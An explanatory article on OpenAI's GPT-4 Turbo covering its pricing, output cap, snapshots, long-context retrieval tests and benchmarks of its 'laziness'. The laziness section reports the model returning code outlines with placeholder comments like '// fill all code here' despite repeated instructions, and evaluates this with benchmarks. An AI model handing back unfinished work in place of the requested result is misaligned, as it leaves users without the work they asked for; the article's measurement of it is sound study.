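# GPT-4 Turbo: OpenAI's 128K-context model of November 2023

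## What OpenAI released and what it cost

GPT-4 Turbo is a large language model that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023 at DevDay, its first developer conference, in San Francisco. It accepted far more text at once than GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched that March, and cost less per unit of text. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-4o, in May 2024 and removed GPT-4 Turbo from its developer platform on 23 October 2026.

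A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes. *Generative AI as Development Platform*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes tokens as "typically words or parts of words". In English, one token averages about three quarters of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one request. Developers' software sends requests to the model through an interface called an API, and developers pay per token. Each request names either a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of the model, or an alias, which is a name that points to a snapshot. For example, gpt-4-1106-preview is a snapshot dated 6 November, and gpt-4-turbo is an alias. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the model's training data holds little or nothing.

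### GPT-4 in October 2023

GPT-4 came with two context window sizes. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service models*, a catalogue of the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, lists 8,192 tokens for the standard version and 32,768 for the larger one, which developers called 8K and 32K. These are roughly 6,000 and 25,000 words, enough for a long article and a short thesis respectively.

Microsoft gives September 2021 as the cutoff for both, so GPT-4's knowledge was more than two years old by autumn 2023. Sam Altman (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, told the DevDay audience that the company was "just as annoyed as all of you, probably more" about this. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, a reference page for the model, gives a cutoff of 1 December 2023. That must be a mistake, since the newest GPT-4 snapshot on the same page dates from June 2023.

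### The announcement

OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo as a preview on 6 November. Its context window held 128,000 tokens, which the company equated to "more than 300 pages of text in a single prompt". That estimate is reasonable, since 128,000 tokens are about 96,000 words, or some 320 words a page. Altman said the window was 16 times as long as GPT-4's 8K window. It was about four times as long as the 32K window, though that version of GPT-4 cost twice as much per token as the 8K one. Altman also said the new model was "much more accurate over a long context", a claim that outsiders soon tested.

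The knowledge cutoff moved to April 2023, seven months before the launch. Most of the other changes gave developers more control over the model's output.

GPT-4 Turbo had a JSON mode, which restricted the model to syntactically correct JSON. Programs use this plain-text format to exchange structured data, and an introductory sentence or a missing bracket can break software that expects it. JSON mode guaranteed only the syntax, so an object could still lack a field that the developer needed. OpenAI added a stronger guarantee in August 2024, under which answers follow a layout that the developer supplies, according to its API changelog. GPT-4 Turbo never gained it, according to *GPT-4 Turbo*, OpenAI's reference page for the model.

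With function calling, which already existed, a developer describes an app's functions to the model, the model returns a JSON object with the arguments for one of them, and the developer's software runs that function. GPT-4 Turbo could return several such calls in one message. OpenAI gave the example of a driver asking a car to open the window and turn off the air conditioning, which had previously taken more than one exchange with the model.

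A language model normally picks each token partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers, which makes bugs harder to reproduce. With the seed parameter, a developer could send the same seed with the same request and get the same answer "most of the time", in OpenAI's wording, though Altman left out that qualification on stage.

Images went through a separate model, gpt-4-vision-preview. OpenAI charged for them by size, and a picture of 1080 by 1080 pixels cost $0.00765, as much as 765 tokens of text. The app Be My Eyes was already using the technology to help people who are blind or have low vision identify products and find their way around a shop.

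ChatGPT's users got the model as well. Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI DevDay*, reported that a gradual rollout there began the same day.

### A long input and a short answer

OpenAI's announcement did not mention that GPT-4 Turbo could write at most 4,096 tokens per reply. Some developers discovered the limit by exceeding it. In *Gpt-4-1106-preview Context Length?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer requested up to 6,000 tokens of output, "a reasonable amount given the 128K token limit", and received an error message stating the maximum. Microsoft lists the same limit for every snapshot of the model.

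The context window limits the combined length of the prompt and the answer, while the output cap limits the answer alone, even if the window has room left. The distinction hardly mattered with the original GPT-4, because OpenAI set both limits at 8,192 tokens and an answer could fill whatever space the prompt had not used. GPT-4 Turbo had a window almost 16 times as large but half the maximum output.

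The output cap allowed about 3,000 words, or ten pages, while the input could run to 300 pages. That was plenty for summarizing a book or answering a question about a contract, but far too little for translating the book or rewriting a large program, so developers had to split those jobs. Rewriting a 100,000-token document at the same length, for example, took 25 requests. If each request had to include the whole document, the developer paid for 2.5 million input tokens to get 100,000 output tokens.

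### Prices

OpenAI quoted its prices per 1,000 tokens, with separate rates for input and output. The last column below shows the cost of one request with a 30,000-token document as input and a 1,000-token answer as output.

| Model | Input | Output | 30,000 tokens in, 1,000 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 8K | $0.03 | $0.06 | does not fit |
| GPT-4 32K | $0.06 | $0.12 | $1.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo 128K | $0.01 | $0.03 | $0.33 |

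On the 32K model the document costs $1.80 and the answer $0.12. On GPT-4 Turbo they cost $0.30 and $0.03, so the total falls by a factor of nearly six. OpenAI advertised a smaller reduction, three times cheaper for input and two times for output, because it compared GPT-4 Turbo with the 8K version.

Altman said GPT-4 Turbo would be more than 2.75 times cheaper than GPT-4 for most customers. The saving depends on the ratio of input to output. With *r* input tokens per output token, the old cost divided by the new one is (0.03*r* + 0.06) / (0.01*r* + 0.03). This is 2 when there is almost no input, reaches 2.75 at *r* = 9, and approaches 3 as the input grows. So if Altman's figure is right, most customers were sending more than nine tokens for each one they received. They gave the model documents, instructions and chat histories and wanted fairly short answers, which may be part of why OpenAI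 could accept a low cap on output.

Altman said developers had told OpenAI that a price cut of 20 to 25% would be a great help. The price fell by a factor of 2.75, or 64%. OpenAI "had to choose one or the other" between price and speed, and put price first.

GPT-4 Turbo's lower price per token saved money for developers who kept sending the same requests as before, but those who used its 300-page window could easily end up with a larger bill. Filling the window with input cost $1.28, and the longest possible answer added another 12 cents. A request to the 8K version of GPT-4 always cost less than 50 cents because so little text fitted into it, though filling the 32K version's window cost $1.97. Developers who used the basic chat interface also had to send the earlier text again with every new question, so ten questions about a document of 100,000 tokens cost more than $10.

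Some customers could not use the full 128K-token window. OpenAI's later reference page for the model lists a limit of 30,000 tokens a minute for the lowest paid tier, less than a quarter of one full window. The same page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, which are the November 2023 rates in different units.

### From preview to stable release

OpenAI issued four versions of GPT-4 Turbo in five months. All of them had the 128,000-token window and the 4,096-token cap.

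| Name | Release | Knowledge cutoff | Accepts images |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 6 November 2023 | April 2023 | No |
| gpt-4-vision-preview | 6 November 2023 | April 2023 | Yes |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 25 January 2024 | December 2023 | No |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 9 April 2024 | December 2023 | Yes |

OpenAI also provided two aliases. It introduced gpt-4-turbo-preview in January 2024 for developers who wanted each new preview automatically. That alias points to the January snapshot, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, and gpt-4-turbo points to the April one.

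The "preview" label on the first three versions mattered to businesses. The developer in the forum thread consulted documentation that described the November model as "not yet suited for production traffic". Microsoft advised its customers against using previews in production. Under its current rules, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview.

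At DevDay, OpenAI said the stable version would follow "in the coming weeks", with image input built in. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), which introduced the January preview, changed that forecast to "in the coming months", and the stable version arrived 22 weeks after DevDay. The January preview was mainly an attempt to stop the model from leaving tasks unfinished. A smaller feature promised at DevDay came closer to schedule. Log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token it chose, were due in "the next few weeks" and appeared on 15 December.

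OpenAI's changelog records the general release of "GPT-4 Turbo with Vision" on 9 April 2024. Developers no longer needed one model for text and another for pictures, and requests with images could now use JSON mode and function calling. On Azure, at least at first, Microsoft supported both features only for text. Outside developers had been able to use the model's vision since November, through the preview, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just dropped a new ‘majorly improved’ version of GPT-4-Turbo* (2024) described the April release as their first access to it.

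In January, 80 days after the launch and before the stable version was out, OpenAI reported that over 70% of requests from GPT-4 API customers had moved to GPT-4 Turbo. The company credited the newer knowledge cutoff, the larger context window and the lower prices, but didn't say how much each had mattered. The figure excludes ChatGPT and measures the share of requests, so a few customers sending many short requests could have a large effect on it. OpenAI gave no totals. Even so, most GPT-4 requests from developers were going to a model that OpenAI had introduced as unfit for production, and it is hard to believe that so many of them were experiments. Developers seem to have cared more about the price cut of nearly two thirds than about the warning.

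### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI disclosed even less about how GPT-4 Turbo worked than it had about GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained to predict the next token and then adjusted with human feedback. Citing competition and safety, the report withholds the model's size and the rest of its architecture, along with the hardware, computing power, training method and make-up of the data. For GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI explained the lower price only by saying that the company had "optimized its performance".

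A standard Transformer compares each token with every token before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. A full window on GPT-4 Turbo would need almost 250 times as many comparisons as a full 8K window. Researchers knew several ways to reduce that burden, but OpenAI did not say which, if any, it had used. It had charged twice as much per token for GPT-4's longer window but charged one rate at any length for GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests that long inputs had become cheaper to process. This evidence is weak, because a company can also set a price below its costs to win customers.

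OpenAI also did not say whether GPT-4 Turbo was a smaller model than GPT-4, though many people inferred this from its name and price. The best-known size figure for either model is an outside estimate that GPT-4 has one trillion parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. The news site Semafor published the estimate, citing unnamed sources. OpenAI has not confirmed it, and confirmation would not reveal the size of GPT-4 Turbo.

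## How well it found facts in a long input

Altman told the DevDay audience that GPT-4 Turbo was much more accurate over long inputs, presumably compared with the older GPT-4. He gave no figure and spent only one sentence on the subject, according to the transcript on VoiceTube. Developers who planned to fill the new window needed to know whether the model would use everything they put into it, and outsiders began testing this within days.

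### A sentence about a sandwich

Greg Kamradt, a developer who makes videos about language models, hid one sentence in a long text and asked GPT-4 Turbo to retrieve it. Developers call this a needle-in-a-haystack test.

The filler was essays by Paul Graham. According to the planted sentence, the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. For each run, Kamradt cut the essays to a chosen length and inserted the sentence at a chosen depth, where 0% is the start of the text and 100% the end. He then asked the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco and told it to use only the supplied text. Another instance of GPT-4 graded the answer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*.

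Kamradt used 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 depths, for 225 combinations. At the shorter lengths the model always found the sentence. Above about 73,000 tokens, or 55,000 words, it began to miss the sentence when it was in the first half of the text. The model found a sentence at the very start at any length.

Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, report weak recall for facts placed at 10–50% depth, while The Decoder gives the range as 7–50%. The difference is probably due to rounding, since fifteen evenly spaced depths are about 7 percentage points apart and the first position below the top would be at 7%.

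The slides also list the 225 individual scores, but not in an order that shows which position each one belongs to. Of these scores, 27 are below 100%. Seven of those are zeros, and the other 20 range from 40% to 85%.

### What so few runs can show

Kamradt tested each combination of length and position only twice at the longer lengths and once at the shorter ones. A model that misses the sentence one time in five would still find it in both runs 64% of the time and get a perfect score on the chart. Most of the partial scores are 55% or 65%, roughly the average of one good answer and one bad one, so the model probably found the sentence in one run and missed it in the other under identical conditions.

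Cost is a likely reason for the small sample. One pass through the grid took about 14 million input tokens, or $144 at launch prices, and 20 runs of every combination would have cost nearly $3,000.

The grid is more informative as a whole. The model made no mistakes in the 120 combinations up to 64,000 tokens. If the runs were independent, its miss rate there was below about 2.5%, with 95% confidence. All 27 imperfect scores came from longer inputs, where about a quarter of the scores were imperfect, and they cluster in the first half of the text, a pattern that chance would not produce. The exact threshold is much less certain. The tested lengths were 9,000 tokens apart, and Dhinakaran and Jolley (2024), in *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, read the same chart as showing a decline from 64,000 tokens and a sharp fall from 100,000.

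More runs would not have cured another weakness of the test, which is that every result came from one sentence in one author's essays.

Based on the results, Kamradt advised developers not to assume that the model will find a given fact, to send less text where they can, and to put important facts at the very beginning or in the second half of the input. The LessWrong post *OpenAI DevDay was this week. What delicious and/or terrifying things await?* reproduces this advice.

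### The expectation of a weak middle

Many readers took Kamradt's chart as confirmation of a result from that summer. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. The researchers changed the position of the passage containing the answer and measured how often the models answered correctly.

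Accuracy was highest when that passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model, the gap between the best and worst positions could exceed 20 percentage points. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages at all. It scored 88.3% when given only the right passage.

Liu and colleagues also compared models with versions of the same models that had larger context windows. The scores were nearly identical on inputs that fit both windows. That was a good reason to be wary of a 128,000-token window, since a model that can accept a long text may not use it well. They tested the 8K version of GPT-4 on only part of the experiment because the full set would have cost over $6,000. It showed a similar pattern at higher accuracy.

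"Lost in the Middle" proposed that claims about how well a model uses long inputs should require showing that a fact's position makes very little difference, by comparing the model's results at its best and worst positions. GPT-4 Turbo fell well short of that standard above 73,000 tokens, where its scores in Kamradt's test ranged from 100% to zero.

But Kamradt did not find a general weakness in the middle of the text. The model had trouble with a sentence at 30% depth but not with one at 70%, though both are equally far from the nearest end. The two experiments also used different inputs. Those in *Lost in the Middle* were only a few thousand tokens long, and GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes at that length in Kamradt's test. They also contained many passages that resembled the right one, whereas little in the startup essays Kamradt used resembled the sentence about a sandwich in Dolores Park.

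### Other tests from November 2023

The Decoder described two more tests from the same week. Shawn Wang, a developer and writer, ran one using data and code from another developer, Louis Knight-Webb. Wang also varied the length of the input and where the facts appeared in it. At 16,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo retrieved 3.5 times as much correct information as the older GPT-4, which is the best early support for Altman's claim. It was still far from reliable, missing about half of the facts at around 25,000 tokens.

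Wang also found that retrieval was good at the start of the document and then declined sharply, whereas in Kamradt's test it recovered in the second half. If both charts are right, the weak region depends on the material as well as the model, so a developer could not safely rely on Kamradt's advice about the second half in general.

Jerry Liu ran the other test. He leads LlamaIndex, which makes software for connecting language models to documents. Liu hid a sentence about his favorite snack, Hot Cheetos, at 11 depths in a financial filing by Uber. The filing was 291,129 tokens long, more than twice what GPT-4 Turbo could accept, so the software had to split it and combine the results. LlamaIndex's *Stress-Testing Long Context LLMs with a Recall Task* gives the code and every answer.

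With one method, the software gave the model a piece of the filing and then asked it to refine its answer as each further piece arrived. The model named the right snack at 8 of 11 depths. With the other method, the software collected separate answers and merged them, and the result was right at only 2 of 11. Both methods used the same model and filing, so most of the difference must come from the software. At two depths the refining method returned "Repeat the original answer", apparently an instruction that the model copied instead of following. Anthropic's Claude 2 was right at 1 of 11 depths with the refining method. Liu's test is useful to someone choosing a way to process very long documents, but it is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 Turbo read its own context window.

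A developer who signed as Juan soon repeated Kamradt's test in *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Juan used the same essays and the same sentence, at seven lengths from 60,000 to 120,000 tokens and seven depths from 20% to 80%, and the model found the sentence in all 49 runs. It also found a sentence about Amazon's revenue at every position tested. When Juan left the planted sentence out, the model correctly reported that the text did not contain the answer.

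Luck is unlikely to explain this. Twenty of the 49 runs fell in Kamradt's weak region, at 80,000 tokens or more and depths of 20–50%. A model that missed the sentence there one time in five would have only about a 1% chance of getting all 20 right. Juan suspected LangChain, a software library that Kamradt's code used to send its requests, because the new test called OpenAI's API directly. This is possible, but nobody in the thread compared runs with and without LangChain while keeping everything else the same.

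### Changing the hidden sentence

One objection to Kamradt's test is that the model had already learned a great deal about San Francisco in training. Dhinakaran and Jolley, of the AI evaluation company Arize, replaced Kamradt's sentence with a random number that changed on every run. The model could not have learned the number in training, and software could grade the answer by searching for the digits, without using another model.

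GPT-4 Turbo's results were close to Kamradt's. It still had trouble with long inputs when the number was near the beginning, so its knowledge of San Francisco can't be the whole explanation. Whiting (2023), a technology blogger, was more positive about the same experiment and was amazed that a model could find a seven-digit number in 126,000 tokens. The model often succeeded, but a developer using it to check a contract also needs to know its failure rate.

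The prompt made a large difference for Claude 2.1, Anthropic's newer model, which had found Kamradt's sentence only 27% of the time. Anthropic reported 98% after changing the hidden sentence to suit the essays and adding a line to the prompt that told the model to return the most relevant sentence first. When Dhinakaran and Jolley tried the extra line alone, misses fell from 165 to 74. Claude 2.1 had apparently tended not to repeat out-of-place claims, and the test had counted those omissions as failures to find the sentence.

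Machlab and Battle (2024), in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, measured how much GPT-4 Turbo's recall depended on which sentence was hidden in the input. They used the January snapshot, gpt-4-0125-preview, and hid three different sentences in Paul Graham's essays, testing each at 25 input lengths and 25 depths, for 625 runs per sentence. GPT-4 Turbo also graded the answers from 1 to 5.

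That scale inflates poor results, because a completely wrong answer still earns one point out of five, or 20%. The last column below shows scores corrected for this, on the assumption that every answer was either perfect or completely wrong.

| Subject of the hidden sentence | Recall score | Implied share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A patent received by a company called PistachioAI | 100% | 100% |
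| The best thing to do in Thornfield Hollow, an invented place | 93.7% | 92% |
| The best thing to do in San Francisco | 68.2% | 60% |

The San Francisco sentence was Kamradt's own. The invented version had the same structure, with made-up names for the town and the park. With the San Francisco sentence, failures increased beyond 32,000 tokens at every depth except the very top and bottom. In its wrong answers, GPT-4 Turbo fell back on what it had learned in training and recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, Fisherman's Wharf and other sights, although the prompt had told it to use only the information provided.

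So the most famous test of this model used an unusually hard sentence, at least for the January snapshot. A user with private company records, which the model had never seen, might expect results closer to the other two. Someone whose document contradicts common knowledge, for example with a revised law or a corrected figure, should expect more trouble. Such documents are common, and a missed fact in one is hard to notice because the model's answer sounds plausible.

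### More than one fact

Finding one sentence is easier than most uses of a long document. *Multi Needle in a Haystack* (Gola, 2024), a post for the company behind LangChain, tested the January snapshot with one, three and ten hidden facts. Each fact named a secret ingredient of the perfect pizza, and the model had to list all of them. Inputs ranged from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

Recall fell as the number of facts rose and as the text grew longer. In one run with ten ingredients and 24,800 tokens, less than a fifth of the window, the model named only the four that came last in the text. Across the runs, it began to miss facts near the start of the text when the length reached about 25,000 tokens, far below the 73,000 at which Kamradt first saw recall problems with a single fact.

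Some decline is expected when a model must find more facts. If it finds each of ten facts 95% of the time, independently, it will return all ten only about 60% of the time. The pizza results were worse than that, and the failures were not independent, since the missing ingredients came from the same part of the text. Such failures are also harder to notice, because a list of four ingredients doesn't show that six are missing, whereas when a model can't find a single fact, its answer may state this.

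Gola then asked for the first letter of each ingredient instead of its name. Even this small extra step lowered the scores. The sample was again small, with three runs per setting.

Models can fail at longer chains of reasoning even when the text is short. The Ancestral Trace Challenge (Li et al., 2024) asks a model to follow family relationships from one statement to the next. Roberts, Han and Albanie note in *Needle Threading* (2024) that it proved challenging even though its inputs reached only about 2,000 tokens, less than 2% of GPT-4 Turbo's window. A larger window does not help with this kind of problem, because the model already has all the facts and fails to connect them.

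### Advertised and usable windows

Roberts and colleagues proposed measuring an effective limit for each task alongside the advertised window. This is the input length up to which a model still does the task accurately enough. On the evidence above, GPT-4 Turbo's effective limit was about 73,000 tokens for Kamradt's sentence, about 25,000 for ten pizza ingredients, and the whole window for the PistachioAI patent.

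Roberts and colleagues tested 17 later models by asking them to look up random strings of characters in long lists. Most had an effective context limit well below the advertised one, and many did worst when the string was near the middle of the list, as *Lost in the Middle* would predict. GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4 Turbo, found a single string every time at every length tested, up to about 128,000 tokens.

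By 2025, the original test had become too easy for strong models. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, a Google paper, reports that the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions very accurately wherever the fact appeared in the document, even when the document was almost as long as the input limit allowed.

Chroma's researchers reached a less favorable conclusion the same year in *Context Rot*. They kept the difficulty of each task constant, changed only the length of the input, and found that the performance of 18 models became uneven as the input grew. They also criticized Kamradt's test for measuring little more than word matching. Its question about the best thing to do in San Francisco repeats much of the sentence that answers it, so a model can find the answer without understanding much. In their own tests, they varied how closely the question resembled the answer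 and added misleading passages.

The two results are compatible, because Google's paper covers simple lookups and Chroma's covers harder ones. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the question, since Google sells access to models with long windows and Chroma sells retrieval software, which searches a collection of documents and sends the model only the relevant passages. Chroma therefore profits if developers distrust long inputs, but that is no reason to dismiss *Context Rot*, especially as Chroma released its code, and Gola and Roberts and colleagues had already seen accuracy fall with length.

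In December 2023, Whiting wondered whether larger windows would soon make such retrieval software unnecessary, and guessed that they would reach several million tokens within a year. The guess about size was good, as Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of two million tokens by late 2024 and Meta's Llama 4 advertised ten million in 2025. Retrieval software is still used, however. In its first report on GPT-4 Turbo, The Decoder had argued for keeping it because searching for a specific fact was more accurate and cost less than sending the whole document. Gemini 2.5 Flash weakens the accuracy argument for simple facts, but not the cost argument.

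## The complaints that it left work unfinished

In the weeks after DevDay, many users complained that GPT-4 had stopped finishing what they asked for, which they called laziness. Programmers would request a complete piece of code and get an outline, with a comment such as "// fill all code here" in place of the difficult part, which someone still had to write. The user who gave this example in the Hugging Face discussion *Re-evaluate GPT-4 ! Add a ELO-graph over time to the leaderboard* added that GPT-4 Turbo kept writing such comments even after repeated instructions not to. People using ChatGPT for other tasks complained too. Science Times (2023) described a user who, the day after Thanksgiving, received a partly completed answer and a suggestion to fill in the remaining data.

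Some complaints were about ChatGPT and others about the model in the API. In ChatGPT, OpenAI adds its own instructions to each conversation and decides which version of the model answers, so during the gradual rollout of GPT-4 Turbo, a user could get a different model from one day to the next. A developer on the API chooses a fixed snapshot and writes the instructions. Laziness is therefore much easier to investigate in the API, and the best evidence comes from there.

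### OpenAI's reply

On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X: "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". The company added that model behavior could be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix.

Several users asked how a model could get lazier if nobody had changed it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, OpenAI replied that the differences could be subtle. Perhaps only some prompts gave worse results, and customers and employees might take a long time to notice. If so, the model had been lazy since at least 11 November, and complaints grew as more people ran into the problem. The gradual rollout in ChatGPT would also have made complaints increase.

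But the reply covered only the model, not whether OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's instructions or the software that runs the model, either of which can affect the answers. When users complained about Claude in 2025, Anthropic blamed bugs and denied ever deliberately lowering quality because of demand (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### The winter break idea

One popular theory was that GPT-4 Turbo had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this by sending the same programming task through the API, telling the model in half of the requests that it was May and in the other half that it was December. With 477 answers for each month, the mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% shorter (Lynch, quoted in Willison, 2023). A t-test, which compares two averages, showed that chance alone would produce so large a gap less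 than once in four million times.

These lengths are in characters, according to the Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*. Saleem's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* gave them as tokens, but they cannot be tokens because the May average would exceed the model's limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the result with 240 answers. Arawjo also objected that the answer lengths did not follow the normal distribution (bell curve) that a t-test assumes, then used a test better suited to such data and again found no difference (van der Watt, 2023, *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*).

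The failed replication is the stronger of Arawjo's two points, because a t-test with 477 answers in each group usually works well even if the data are not normal. Arawjo's post does not make clear whether "N=240" means 240 answers per month or 240 in total. Given the standard deviation of about 630 characters that Lynch's figures imply, a test with 240 answers per month would have detected the difference, if it were real, about 96% of the time, and one with 120 per month about 74%. An earlier attempt with 80 answers per month, which the Ximalaya team also describes, found no significant difference either (p ≈ 0.089), but a test that small would miss an effect of this size almost half the time.

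Lynch's result would explain little about the complaints even if it were correct. They began in November, and an answer that is 5% shorter can still be complete. Lynch also tested only one task, so the effect might not appear on others.

### Aider's refactoring benchmark

The most careful measurements are in *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* by Paul Gauthier, who develops Aider, a tool that lets language models edit a programming project's files. On Aider's existing benchmark of 133 short Python exercises, GPT-4 Turbo was lazy in only two or three, all among the longest, so Gauthier built a benchmark from larger files.

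A script searched nine popular open-source Python projects and found 89 suitable files. In each, the model had to refactor, or reorganize, the code by turning one method (a function that belongs to a class) into a standalone function and updating the code that called it. These tasks need little ingenuity, since the model mostly has to copy existing code to another place, but they give it many chances to write "include original method body" instead of the body.

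Software graded the results by counting the elements in the code's structure. To pass, an edited file had to meet four conditions:

- It was still valid Python.
- The new standalone function existed.
- The function had about as many elements as the original method.
- The original class was still there and had shrunk by about the same amount.

The third condition catches a model that replaces code with a comment. Gauthier acknowledged that the four conditions do not rigorously test whether the refactoring is correct. None of them requires the edited program to run.

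Aider had been asking models for edits in a search-and-replace format, in which the model copies the lines it wants to change and then writes the new ones. Gauthier compared this with unified diffs, a standard format that marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign:

```
 def greet(name):
-    print("Hello")
+    print("Hello, " + name)
```

With the search-and-replace format, gpt-4-1106-preview passed 20% of the tasks and wrote lazy comments in 12 of them. With unified diffs, it passed 61% and wrote lazy comments in four.

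Reduced laziness explains only part of the improvement in the score. The model passed about 36 more tasks, but the number with lazy comments fell by only eight, so the other 28 or so must have another explanation. In some, the model may have left out code without a comment. In many, the edit was probably faulty, for example because the lines to replace did not match the file. Gauthier's version of the format made such errors less likely because it left out line numbers, which GPT-4 handles badly, and its instructions asked for whole blocks of code rather than scattered changes. Without those instructions, editing errors rose by 30–50%.

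Gauthier suggested that unified diffs reduce laziness because programs normally read them, so the model is less likely to leave informal notes for a person. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark did not test it.

The advantage of unified diffs does not hold for every model. In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) gave newer models the old and new versions of some code and asked for the edit that turns the old version into the new one. GPT-4o produced an exactly correct edit 73% of the time with search-and-replace and 41% with standard unified diffs. This test measures how well a model can write a format, not laziness, because the model is given the finished code.

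### Appeals to sympathy

Users had their own remedies. One person who replied to OpenAI's post on X reported that telling ChatGPT "I don't have fingers" worked, and Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* presented it as fact that such claims work.

Gauthier tried a prompt that said the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatized by truncated code. The prompt lowered scores with both edit formats. Because it combined all four claims, the result does not show whether any one would help by itself, and ChatGPT might respond differently. Still, Gauthier tested it on 89 tasks, while most of the success stories came from people who had tried the trick a few times.

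### Was the older GPT-4 less lazy?

Gauthier also tested the GPT-4 snapshot of June 2023. It passed 26% of the tasks with search-and-replace and 59% with unified diffs, close to GPT-4 Turbo's results. But 28% of the files were too large for its 8K context window, so it could not have scored above 72%. On the files that did fit, it passed about 36% of the tasks with search-and-replace and 82% with unified diffs.

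| Model and tasks | Search-and-replace | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, all tasks | 20% | 61% |
| June GPT-4, all tasks | 26% | 59% |
| June GPT-4, tasks that fit its window | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, highest possible score on those same tasks | 28% | 85% |

The older model's scores of 36% and 82% are well above GPT-4 Turbo's 20% and 61%, but they cover only the files that fit in its context window. Those files were shorter and probably easier for both models, so the gap may overstate any decline. A fair comparison would need GPT-4 Turbo's score on the same files, which Gauthier did not report.

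The last row gives an upper limit for that score, assuming that every task GPT-4 Turbo passed had files that fit the older model's context window. With unified diffs, GPT-4 Turbo could have been slightly better than its predecessor. With search-and-replace, it was worse even at this limit, but only by about five tasks out of 64, which could be chance. The scores also reflect every kind of failure, and Gauthier did not say how many lazy comments the June model wrote, so the benchmark shows that GPT-4 Turbo was sometimes lazy but not that it was lazier than GPT-4.

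### The January fix

OpenAI said that gpt-4-0125-preview, the snapshot of 25 January 2024, would complete tasks such as code generation "more thoroughly" and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". The company gave no measurements, and The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5* noted that it did not explain what it had fixed. TechRadar's *Has ChatGPT been getting a little lazy for you?* reported that the update at first applied only to the preview model in the API and not to ChatGPT.

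On 4 February, Altman wrote on X that the model "should now be much less lazy". Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, took this to refer to a ChatGPT update. It may have been a different update from January's.

Aider's benchmark, however, found the January snapshot lazier than the November one, according to a developer's post on the forum of Cursor, a code editor. The post gives no scores. According to a summary by Best of AI, the stable version of April 2024 passed 34% of the refactoring tasks, and Aider called it the laziest of all the GPT-4 Turbo models. Aider kept the November snapshot as its default.

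A fall from 61% to 34% on 89 tasks is too large to be luck. Some of it may come from changes to Aider's own software in the four months between the tests, or from edits that failed for reasons other than laziness. OpenAI may also have tested different work, since a model can become more thorough at writing new code and less thorough at copying old code. But OpenAI published no evidence for this, so the claim of a fix is supported only by its own statement, while the best public benchmark suggests that the problem got worse.

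GPT-4o did much better in May 2024, scoring 62.9% on the refactoring tasks, though Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus led with 72.3%, according to Best of AI's *GPT-4o takes #1 & #2 on the Aider LLM leaderboards* (2024).

### Possible causes

Many users suspected that OpenAI had shortened the model's answers to save money. Shorter answers take less computing power, and Semafor cited an estimate that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run. This shows a motive but not that OpenAI acted on it, and the company denied that the change was intentional. The motive is also weaker in the API, where developers pay for each output token and shorter answers reduce OpenAI's revenue along with its costs, yet the model left work unfinished there too. OpenAI could have trained the model to be brief for ChatGPT and then sold the same model to developers, but there is no direct evidence of this.

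The Decoder described a related hypothesis, that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4 Turbo from a larger model. Distillation means training a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one, and some knowledge can be lost. This might explain why GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer problems than GPT-4 on one coding benchmark. It is a poor explanation for laziness, because copying a method doesn't require the knowledge that distillation can lose. GPT-4 Turbo's score also jumped to 61% with another edit format, which shows that it could do many of the tasks it had failed.

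The output cap is an unlikely culprit as well. Lynch's answers averaged about 1,000 tokens, a quarter of the maximum.

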